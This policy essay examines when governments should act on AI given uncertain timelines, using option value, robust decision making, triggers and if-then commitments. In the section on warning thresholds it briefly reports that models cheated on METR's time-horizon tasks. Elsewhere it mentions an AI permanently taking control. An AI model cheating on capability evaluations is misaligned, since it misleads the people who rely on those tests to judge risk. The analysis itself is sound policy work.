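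The new deadlines allow six or seven years from the 2024 standards for a job that has usually taken 10 to 20. NIST said in guidance that the deadlines "leave little margin", as Coker (2026) reported in October in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late" because adversaries are already collecting messages. No deadline can protect the messages they have already copied, and each year of delay adds to those they may one day read.

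Moving early was also risky. SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, looked promising until two researchers in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An agency that had rushed to replace its existing encryption with SIKE would have been less secure, because the old encryption still worked, even if it might fail in the future.

Agencies can reduce this danger without waiting. NIST's new guidance allows particularly sensitive systems to combine conventional and post-quantum encryption, which takes more computing but means an attacker has to break both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes "crypto-agility", which means separating applications from their encryption methods so that a security team can change the method without rebuilding the application. This applies Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions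 that are easy to correct. The federal plan also schedules planning and discovery, then pilots, before the main deadlines. Finding out where an agency uses vulnerable encryption is useful whichever replacement it chooses.

Mosca's secrecy period has an equivalent in AI policy wherever a decision made now will still bind people after transformative AI arrives. A government that grants a 15-year operating licence in 2027 fixes the terms until 2042. Rewriting the standard licence might take only a year, but the government needs to do it well before AI makes the old terms dangerous.

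In most other ways, encryption is an easier problem than AI-driven unemployment. Experts agree on what a quantum computer would break, and they have replacements to install. Officials preparing for AI-driven unemployment don't know how large the layoffs will be or which kind of support will work, so they have more to gain from waiting for evidence.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call this gain option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early account of it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and people will later learn more about the area's value. A planner who compares only today's expected benefits will develop too readily, because only preserving the area keeps both choices open for next year. This holds even if the planner is not averse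 to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of $773. The company gives up the first year's sales by waiting, but still comes out $173 ahead on average because it can avoid a bad investment.

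In both examples, acting is hard to reverse and waiting is safe. With AI, waiting can be irreversible too. Suppose a measure costs 10 and would fully prevent a harm of 100, but there is only a 30% chance that the harm is real. The government can act now, or wait until it knows whether the harm is real. If it is, there is a chance q that the harm occurs before the government can respond.

Acting now costs 10. If the government waits and the harm is not real, it pays nothing. If the harm is real, it suffers the 100 with probability q and otherwise pays 10 for the measure. The average cost of waiting is therefore

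0.3 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 3 + 27q

If there is no danger of being late, waiting costs 3 on average, which is 7 less than acting now. That saving disappears when q, the chance of being late, reaches 7/27, or about 0.26. If q is one half, waiting costs 16.5. Never acting costs 30, so even a government that should wait needs to be ready to act when the evidence comes.

Planners can get q from a timeline. If the evidence will take two years to arrive and the measure another three to put in place, q is the probability that the harm comes within five years, given that it is real. A government can lower q by shortening either period, for example by paying for better tests or by drafting the law while the tests are under way.

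The example so far assumes that acting too early wastes only the cost of the measure. But a premature rule can also be hard to undo, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Regulators build careers around it, and companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay as well. Suppose that, if the harm turns out not to be real, the rule costs a further 10 before it is repealed. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17, and waiting is better until q reaches about 0.52. In this example, the difficulty of repeal doubles the risk of being late that a government should accept.

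### Adopting slowly while learning

Another way to keep a choice open is to slow down the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

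When the potential damage is large, a sector should switch only if this year's gain in output is greater than

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the technology)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half, so the yearly chance of being caught in an irreversible disaster starts at 0.5%. This small chance matters because the loss continues forever, and they assume that each year's damage is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology.

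Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. With their figures, μ falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology allows growth of 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it allows 3.8%.

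A better technology can spread more slowly for two reasons. Damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of them. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which the example sets at 4%. At that rate, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 today, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500. The 60-year figure is largely a result of the narrow gap between 3.8% and 4%. When damages are small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds adoption up instead.

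Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they cause. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about every sector to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler policy, a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors use the technology freely and high-damage sectors may not use it until a set date. They think the European Union follows a similar logic when it places stricter duties on high-risk uses.

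Acemoglu and Lensman's results depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025) shows in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators instead learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using AI once they discover a harm. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that early use might produce knowledge, and suggest that further work study experiments in a few sectors.

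Whether to start early or wait for evidence depends on the harm. Nobody can learn how office automation affects wages until some offices automate, and an employer can usually hire people again. But a laboratory can test whether an AI model helps to design pathogens before the model is released to the public, and a developer who has published a model's full code and parameters cannot get the copies back. Gradual adoption of AI in offices is therefore compatible with a ban on releasing untested models, though the two policies seem to belong to opposite sides of the argument.

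Early rules may also prevent people from developing useful things. In an earlier draft, Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. The result suggests that even the prospect of a rule can change what companies work on, though fewer patents may not mean fewer useful implants, and liability differs from a safety test. In the invented case, this kind of loss should be counted with the extra 10.

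### When waiting does not bring an answer

The case for waiting assumes that people will learn something by waiting. Ord warns, however, that the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to be resolved in time, which would leave only the crudest responses. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that waiting for experts to agree is not viable, because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

The invented case can show how much this matters. Let r be the chance that waiting produces the evidence. If it doesn't, and the harm has not yet struck, the government is back where it started and pays 10 for the measure after all. The average cost of waiting becomes

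10 − 7r + 27q

If the evidence is certain to arrive, waiting is worthwhile as long as q, the risk of being late, is below 0.26. That threshold falls to 0.13 if the evidence has an even chance of arriving, and to 0.03 if the chance is one in ten, so in that last case almost any risk of being late is a reason to act now.

Ord's reply is strong against a minister who wants to know the arrival date first, but weaker against one who is waiting for the answer to a narrower question. A two-year trial could show whether portable benefits reach people who change jobs often, even though it would not show when AI will automate those jobs. Long before anyone agrees on a timeline, evaluators may also learn whether a safety test is reliable. A government that delays should therefore be able to name the question it expects to answer, the work that will answer it, and the date it expects the answer by, and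 if it cannot, r is probably close to zero.

### The cost of changing course

New evidence should change a plan only if the improvement is worth more than the change costs. Suppose the testing laboratory has opened and costs €50 million a year to run. Closing it and later rehiring its staff would cost €150 million in total. Even if the laboratory would have done nothing useful while open, the government would save money only if it stayed closed for more than three years.

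AI forecasts can reverse much faster than that. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for autonomous coding, and in April 2026 it brought the date forward. A government that closed the laboratory after the December revision and reopened it after the April one would have saved about €17 million in running costs and spent €150 million on the closure and reopening.

It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for closing a laboratory than for opening one. Dixit and Pindyck found the same pattern in business, where a company may keep a factory running at prices too low to persuade it to build a new one. On the laboratory's figures, the government should open it if the yearly chance of a dangerous model is above 2.5%. Closing it for an expected five years would save €250 million in running costs, less €150 million for closing and reopening. The net saving of €100 million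 is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is below 1%. Between 1% and 2.5%, a government should keep a laboratory it already has but not build a new one.

Sarma and colleagues warn against stopping and starting research and training. They also want support for both, and for computing infrastructure, to continue whatever anyone believes about timelines, partly so that a country does not fall behind more consistent competitors. That is sensible advice for ordinary revisions to timelines, but it would be too strong as a rule for every programme. If several years of evidence showed that a programme could not produce anything before it was needed, the cost of closing it would not be a good enough reason to keep it open.

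When the government changes course, people outside it also bear costs. A supplier that planned to replace its encryption by 2035 may now have to do so by 2030 to keep selling to federal agencies. If the government later postponed that deadline, suppliers that had hurried would have spent money unnecessarily, and they might take the next deadline less seriously.

### Laws with dates in them

The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when a legislature fixes dates years ahead. The Act became law in August 2024 and sets requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August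 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it pointed out that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. A change in AI forecasts was not the main reason. Legislators had given companies two years to prepare, but the companies could not finish preparing without the standards, which also took time to develop. By contrast, NIST had its encryption standards ready before the White House set binding dates for using them.

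The delay is worthwhile if having the standards before the duties apply saves companies and regulators more than the public loses from 16 months without the duties. That comparison hardly depends on when transformative AI will arrive, since the duties concern systems that employers and public authorities can use today. But regulators also lose 16 months of practice in supervising AI, which would matter a great deal if much more capable systems appeared in 2028. And companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that bet on a postponement gained from it.

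A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes it safer to act early, because a mistaken rule ends even if nobody repeals it. In the invented case, a premature rule cost an extra 10 because it was hard to remove. If an expiry date reduced that to 2, acting now would cost 11.4 instead of 17, and waiting would be better only if q was below about 0.31, compared with 0.52 without the expiry date. Acemoglu and Lensman's proposed sandbox is also a kind of sunset clause, because its ban on high-damage uses ends on a set date.

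Legislatures do not always reconsider a law when it is due to expire. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, expired at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and Congress did not revive it until November. A law on testing AI models could lapse in the same way just as a dangerous model appeared.

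Under a review clause, a law stays in force while somebody examines whether it still works. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. AI can change a lot in four years; at the end of 2022, ChatGPT was only a few weeks old. Sarma and colleagues think even yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

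Many AI rules apply to models above a threshold, such as a set amount of training compute. A review of these rules is also of little use if the reviewers can only raise or lower the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure too, because the quantity that identifies dangerous models today may not do so later.

Expiry dates should account for lead times, as the starting rule does. If a testing law takes effect in 2028, regulators need three years to see how well it works, and a renewal bill takes two years to pass, then the law should not expire before 2033. If it expired earlier, the legislature would have to start on the renewal before it had the evidence that the sunset clause was meant to allow time to collect.

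## Choosing measures that hold up across many arrival dates

A government that expects AI to cause mass layoffs could pass and fund a full income-support scheme as fast as possible. It could instead build capacity in stages, starting with the payment system and a few trials and adding larger benefits later. Or it could wait until the layoffs begin. Each plan suits a different arrival date, so a government that picks the best plan for the date it thinks most likely may do badly if that forecast is wrong.

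Planners call this approach "predict-then-act". *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways it fails under deep uncertainty. Either people cannot agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they are overconfident and the plan breaks down when the future turns out differently.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes describe an alternative, now called robust decision making, in the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners list their options, calculate how each would perform in a large number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which each one fails. They then revise the options to remove the worst failures and test them all again. Planners don't have to agree on probabilities before they start, and the process helps them learn which of their disagreements affect the choice.

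The book's main example is sustainable development. Fixed environmental policies failed in some futures because they were too weak, and in others because they were too expensive. A policy that set a target but relaxed it if costs rose too high did acceptably well in far more futures.

### Three plans, three arrival dates

The table applies the method to a very small example with invented numbers. Each loss combines the government's advance spending with the harm its plan fails to prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the difference between that loss and the smallest loss among the three plans for the same arrival date.

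| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 20 (0) | 25 (10) | 40 (35) | 35 |
| Staged capacity building | 35 (15) | 15 (0) | 20 (15) | 15 |
| Waiting | 100 (80) | 45 (30) | 5 (0) | 80 |

Staged building is the best plan for only one of the three dates, but it is never more than 15 worse than the best plan. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore choose it.

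Now suppose the government thinks there is a 70% chance of arrival in 2028, 20% in 2035 and 10% in 2050. The expected loss from the crash programme is

0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 40 = 23

The same calculation gives 29.5 for staged building and 79.5 for waiting, so a government that wants the lowest expected loss should choose the crash programme.

### What each rule assumes

The expected-loss rule requires probabilities that are good enough to act on. It also treats a certain loss of 23 as equivalent to a gamble with an average loss of 23, which may not suit a government that would lose office, or its ability to borrow, after a very bad result.

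The regret rule needs no probabilities, but it also makes no use of them when they are informative. It would still select staged building if the government were 99% sure that AI would arrive in 2028. It also treats 15 of regret from unprotected workers as equal to 15 from wasted spending. Its result can also depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth plan that loses nothing if AI arrives in 2028 but 150 if it arrives later. The largest regret from staged building rises to 35, the same as the crash programme's, although neither plan has changed.

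A government can also use a range of probabilities. Suppose its advisers put the chance of arrival in 2028 anywhere between 10% and 70%, but agree that 2035 is twice as likely as 2050. The crash programme has the lower expected loss if the chance of arrival in 2028 is above about 47%. If the true chance is 70%, the expected loss from staged building is 6.5 higher than from the crash programme. If it is 10%, the expected loss from the crash programme is 10.5 higher. A government that can't narrow the range has some reason to prefer staged building, because its largest possible excess loss is smaller. Its advisers can focus their debate on whether the chance is above or below 47%.

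The government can also improve the options. Staged building does badly if AI arrives in 2028 because the permanent scheme isn't ready, so officials could draft an emergency payments law now. Suppose this adds 1 to the plan's loss but reduces the loss from an early arrival by 12. Officials could also put off the most expensive stage until there is more evidence that workers will need it, which reduces the loss by 4 if AI does not arrive until 2050. The revised plan loses 24, 16 or 17, depending on the date. Its largest regret is 12 and its expected loss is 21.7 on the 70% forecast, so it beats all three original plans under both rules. Real revisions won't always work this well, but the main purpose of the method is to find them.

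### Planning the changes of course

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning later revisions in advance. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough, what could replace it, and how long the replacement would take to put in place. They draw the results much like a metro map, where each line is a measure and each interchange is a chance to switch to another.

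The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, is a well-known example of this kind of planning and predates the 2013 paper. When the Environment Agency prepared it, the sea seemed likely to rise by about a metre this century but could rise by 2.7 metres in the worst case. Building for the worst case immediately would have been very expensive and perhaps unnecessary. The agency planned to maintain the existing defences first, raise the river walls later, and postpone the decision about replacing the Thames Barrier, while keeping land free for whatever London might need.

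Suppose, to simplify, that higher walls can handle another half-metre of sea-level rise. They will be high enough for 50 years if the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and for 100 years if it rises half as fast. If a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, the city has to decide on it after 20 years in the first case and after 70 in the second. Planners can raise the walls today without knowing which case they are in.

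The agency reviews the plan as evidence comes in. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and called for a decision on the barrier's future by 2040.

A government could plan an unemployment scheme in a similar way. The same payment system could deliver temporary benefits at first, then permanent income support once retraining no longer led to jobs. The government would also need signals for when to switch. These are harder to choose for AI than for a river, because the sea rises slowly and engineers can measure it accurately, while AI capabilities may improve suddenly. In that case, the government might need the last measure in its plan before it had finished the first.

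### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

Sarma and colleagues similarly divide AI policies into robust and timeline-contingent measures. Robust measures are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through methods quite different from today's. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if AI arrives early, as with strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives late, as with a wait-and-see approach to employment.

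The division is useful because it makes officials state which dates their policy depends on. But whether a measure is robust also depends on its lead time. Testing is on the robust list, yet if work on the laboratory started in 2027, its three-year lead time means it would not be ready to test a dangerous model that appeared in 2028. A small team that tests models on rented computers might be ready in six months. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest timelines, and say that governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

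For security, they recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability does much more harm than building testing capacity too early. This is a good argument for testing, which is fairly cheap and easy to scale back, but a weaker one for a strict licensing law, which could do far more harm than testing if AI arrived late.

A funder should also check who benefits when someone calls a measure robust. Sarma and colleagues include forecasting research and independent evaluation in their list of robust measures, and name RAND among the organisations that already do some of this evaluation. They may well be right about these measures, but the funder should still ask what each project would have achieved by 2050 if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

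### Economic policies for mild and severe disruption

Economic policies are harder to sort by date, because their value also depends on how many jobs AI eliminates and who receives the income. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine long-term scenarios for the American economy with different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They conclude that policies robust to different scenarios "would be especially valuable".

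In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for durability across scenarios, effects on welfare and democratic empowerment, and feasibility. It makes sense to rate these separately, because a benefit might work well at every level of unemployment but never get through a legislature.

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses 24 interventions under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

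A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. Suppose a government guarantees €12,000 a year and takes back 50 cents for every euro earned. Someone who loses their job and doesn't find another receives €12,000, someone who finds part-time work for €10,000 receives €7,000, and payments stop at earnings of €24,000. If AI causes layoffs, spending rises with the number of layoffs without a new law, so nobody has to predict their date or severity in advance.

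However, the scheme holds up only if the government can pay for it. Taxes on labour raise about two-thirds of American federal revenue, according to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, so revenue would fall just as more people claimed the benefit. RAND's four scenarios vary in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies charge monopoly prices for AI. RAND warns that displacing even 10% of high earners would be a fiscal shock comparable to a recession. Tax revenue recovers if those workers eventually find comparable jobs. If they don't, a negative income tax that depends on taxing wages could run short in the scenario where people need it most. The benefit is therefore robust only if the government also reforms taxes.

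AI companies have made similar lists. Anthropic separates policy ideas that suit nearly all scenarios from ideas for faster or more disruptive change. Its ideas include reforming the permit system, which could also help AI companies build data centres. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority in a scenario with 10% unemployment. The company thinks governments would need lasting income replacement and new sources of tax revenue if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, but it is less certain about what would work in that case.

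### Scenarios that stop at 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. They range from a plateau to an acceleration (Xavier, 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*). The OECD does not give them probabilities, and says that current evidence cannot rule any of them out.

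Xavier recommends that public bodies design rules they can still use in any of these futures, and that they classify each use of AI partly by how easy its errors are to reverse. A ministry that uses AI to sort its letters can correct a mistake the next day, but someone wrongly refused a benefit may lose their home. This is sensible advice, but Xavier presents it as a synthesis of other work and has not tested it.

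Short scenarios can also make slow measures look worse than they are. In all of the OECD's scenarios, the unemployment scheme with the six-year lead time will have cost money and paid out nothing by 2030, but it could still be very valuable if mass layoffs began in 2035. Planners therefore need scenarios that run well beyond the longest lead time of any measure they are considering.

### The case for resilience

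Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI safety in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but recognise that others disagree, and prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind those policies turn out to be wrong. They think resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, meets this standard. They favour measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, and help for defenders who want to use AI against cyberattacks.

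They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If nonproliferation fails and a dangerous model spreads, society may have built few other defences. Even if it succeeds, it concentrates power and leaves many users dependent on the same few systems, so one flaw can affect them all.

Mengesha reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that progress will be slow. Mengesha thinks companies focus their safety policies on preventing harm and neglect how everyone would coordinate if prevention failed. Even 99% reliable prevention, Mengesha argues, is unlikely to contain every failure. If a safeguard had a 1% chance of failing on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Companies have little reason to invest in resilience, because they would bear the costs while most of the benefits went to others.

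The case for resilience is most convincing for harms that society can survive and repair. For example, a hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack. Resilience would not help if an AI system took control permanently, and faster vaccine production would help only partly against an engineered pandemic that killed millions in its first weeks. People who take these dangers seriously will also want prevention, including some restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor would reject. But most of the measures they list don't conflict with prevention, and people who disagree about timelines can support them for different reasons.

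### Choosing the futures

A plan may look robust only because somebody left out the futures in which it fails. In the invented table, removing 2050 reduces the crash programme's largest regret from 35 to 10 and makes it the better choice. Adding 2027 can also make the crash programme the better choice. If it lost 50 in that year, while staged building lost 90 and waiting lost 100, the largest regret from staged building would rise to 40 and the crash programme's would stay at 35. Someone who excludes a date as too implausible is making a judgement about probability, even when using a rule that is supposed to work without probabilities.

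Defenders of robust decision making reply that three dates are far too few. A full analysis varies many assumptions across hundreds or thousands of futures, and a computer searches for the combinations in which a plan fails. Planners can publish these combinations and let critics add to them. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios for a public registry, where companies and agencies would file their planned responses. This would make it harder to leave out inconvenient futures, but it wouldn't help with a danger nobody on the panel had thought of or a mistake in the model that calculates the losses.

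### Too little for an early arrival

Robust measures may also be too weak if AI arrives soon. A moderate scheme that would do acceptably well whether AI arrived in 2035 or 2050 could be badly inadequate if it arrived in 2028. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 account of 26 tabletop games about AI-driven crises, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers much faster than retraining, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. The games usually lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, so they are better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how quickly layoffs would happen.

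One reply is to judge the measures as a set rather than separately. A measure that is useful only if transformative AI arrives early can belong in a robust plan if it is cheap, like the emergency payments law in the revised plan. RAND similarly recommends emergency fiscal tools that legislatures authorise before a crisis, along with trials of basic income and shorter working weeks.

Sarma and colleagues go further, suggesting that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is plausible for planning itself, since officials who have rehearsed a sudden crisis will probably handle a slow one better, but less plausible for spending. In the invented table, for example, the crash programme is the best plan for 2028 and the worst for 2050.

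### Putting numbers on the losses

Few researchers have applied these methods quantitatively to AI governance. Flood engineers can estimate how high the water will reach and what it will destroy, but nobody has comparable estimates of what a testing laboratory or a whistleblower law would prevent. Mengesha's argument is conceptual, and the Google DeepMind assessment of 24 interventions relies on an evaluation by several AI agents rather than on observations of how the policies perform. RAND's tax scenarios come closer because they use a budget model, but they estimate revenue, which is much easier to model than the harm from a dangerous AI system.

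Even rough numbers can show which estimate matters most. With a 70% chance of arrival in 2028, the original staged plan has a higher expected loss than the crash programme because it loses 35 if AI arrives that year. If that loss were below about 25.7, the staged plan would be better at the same forecast. Officials could therefore learn more by rehearsing payments to a million newly unemployed people, to see how quickly they could make them, than by arguing again about whether the chance of arrival in 2028 is 65% or 70%.

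## Tying action to observed events

A government that builds its unemployment scheme in stages needs a way to decide when to begin the next stage. It can leave that decision to whoever is in office at the time, or adopt a trigger: an observable event that officials choose in advance to start a reassessment or an action.

"We will act if AI becomes dangerous" is too vague to be a trigger, because people could argue indefinitely about whether AI had become dangerous. A usable trigger has five parts, which the table shows for two invented cases.

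| Part | Help with biological weapons | Mass layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How often novices using the model complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles weapons work | Share of the workforce claiming unemployment benefit |
| Threshold | Twice as often as novices without the model | Two percentage points above the past year's lowest level |
| Action | The developer withholds the model until its safeguards pass an outside test | Higher payments for six months |
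| Authority | The head of the testing agency | The benefits office, under a law already in force |
| Time left | Months until a competitor has a similar model | Weeks until laid-off workers run out of savings |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. If nobody has the power to withhold the model, the agency can only publish its finding. If the safeguards take a year to build and a competitor will have a similar model in three months, the agency needed an earlier warning.

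The Federation of American Scientists suggests basing thresholds on what a system can do in practice, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, rather than on academic test scores. A defence ministry can learn very little from a model's score on a law school entrance exam about whether the model could help an enemy build a weapon.

### Matching the trigger to the harm

Sarma and colleagues propose different triggers for different areas of policy. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, and economic measures can respond to observed effects such as layoffs and falling wages. Support for research, infrastructure and training needs no trigger, because it should continue however timelines change.

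A trigger that doesn't fit its policy can be worse than no trigger. If a government tied its biosecurity rules to observed harm, the rules would take effect only after an attack. Unemployment payments tied to a capability test might start years before any employer used the tested model to replace staff.

Even in security, a new capability isn't always a new danger. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in, but it can also help defenders repair the flaws first. Sarma and colleagues therefore want officials to consider whether a capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. This assessment is sensible, but it takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to have a trigger.

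### How early a trigger has to fire

If the action takes time, the threshold has to be well below the level at which the harm begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system with a time horizon of 160 hours could carry out a serious cyberattack alone. Time horizons are doubling every four months, and the government needs a year to strengthen its defences. A year is three doublings, so the trigger has to fire at 20 hours. If test results also arrive two months late, the threshold has to be about 14 hours. In general,

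warning threshold = danger level ÷ 2^((response time + reporting delay) ÷ doubling time)

The government no longer needs to forecast the year the dangerous system will arrive, but it still needs to forecast the pace of progress. If time horizons began to double every two months, the 20-hour threshold would give only six months' warning.

A plan that ties action to observed events also needs an indicator that somebody can measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. METR's time horizon seems suited to measuring the first condition, but the result can depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more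 than 270 depending on that choice. If the threshold is two working weeks, or about 80 hours, the scoring method determines whether the model meets it.

METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so even the 20-hour warning threshold in the invented case would be beyond what it can measure well. A government that wanted to use that threshold would first have to pay for longer tasks and agree on how to score cheating.

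### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator promises to take a specified precaution if an AI system shows a specified capability, and to delay release or further development if the precaution isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

His main example is a model that can advise people on making chemical and biological weapons. The advice would be good enough to give a malicious person without deep expertise, but with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model could do this would have to ensure that determined users could not get the advice out of it. The developer would also have to make it highly unlikely that terrorists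 could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model, or even store it.

People with very different timelines can accept such a promise, because those who expect the capability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect the promise to require little more than testing. The developer still has to estimate when the capability will arrive, because it has to build the safeguards beforehand. Karnofsky counts this planning as one of the promise's benefits. He also warned in 2024 that nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything. If that problem remains unsolved when the capability appears, the promise will require the developer to stop.

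The capability is also hard to test for. The ideal experiment, giving novices a model and seeing whether they could make a weapon, is too dangerous. Researchers can use harmless laboratory tasks that involve similar difficulties, but these are slow and expensive. They can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future model, to find out where novices most need help. Most tests in 2024 were simpler and consisted of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than helping a novice make a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, while one that does well may or may not be.

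Anthropic had trouble applying its own thresholds. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company said that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove that there was one. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest a model is near the threshold. This makes a late response less likely but produces more false alarms.

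### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A test detects 80% of the models that have crossed it, and wrongly flags 10% of those that have not. If the test flags this model, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 47%

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed the threshold, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 safe ones. More than half of the flagged models would therefore be safe, even though the test would classify most models correctly.

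The answer depends heavily on the probability before the test, which has to come from a forecast or from earlier tests.

| Chance before the test | After an alarm | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |

Two officials who expect transformative AI at different times can see the same result and reasonably disagree about what it shows. They could avoid having that argument under pressure by agreeing in advance on a starting probability.

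A 47% chance can easily justify action. Suppose delaying the model costs €100 million and would prevent all the harm. With a starting probability of 10%, the delay is worthwhile after an alarm if the harm would be more than about €210 million, and after a clear result only if it would be more than about €4.2 billion. The test is useful between those two figures. Below that range, the developer should release the model whatever the result, and above it the developer should delay, at least until it has a better test. If the model could help someone start a pandemic, the expected harm could be above €4.2 billion even if an attack was unlikely.

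With a buffer, the test might detect 95% of dangerous models but flag 30% of safe ones. An alarm would mean only a 26% chance that the model was dangerous, while a clear result would reduce the chance to 0.8%. The test is therefore better suited to triggering light precautions than burdensome ones.

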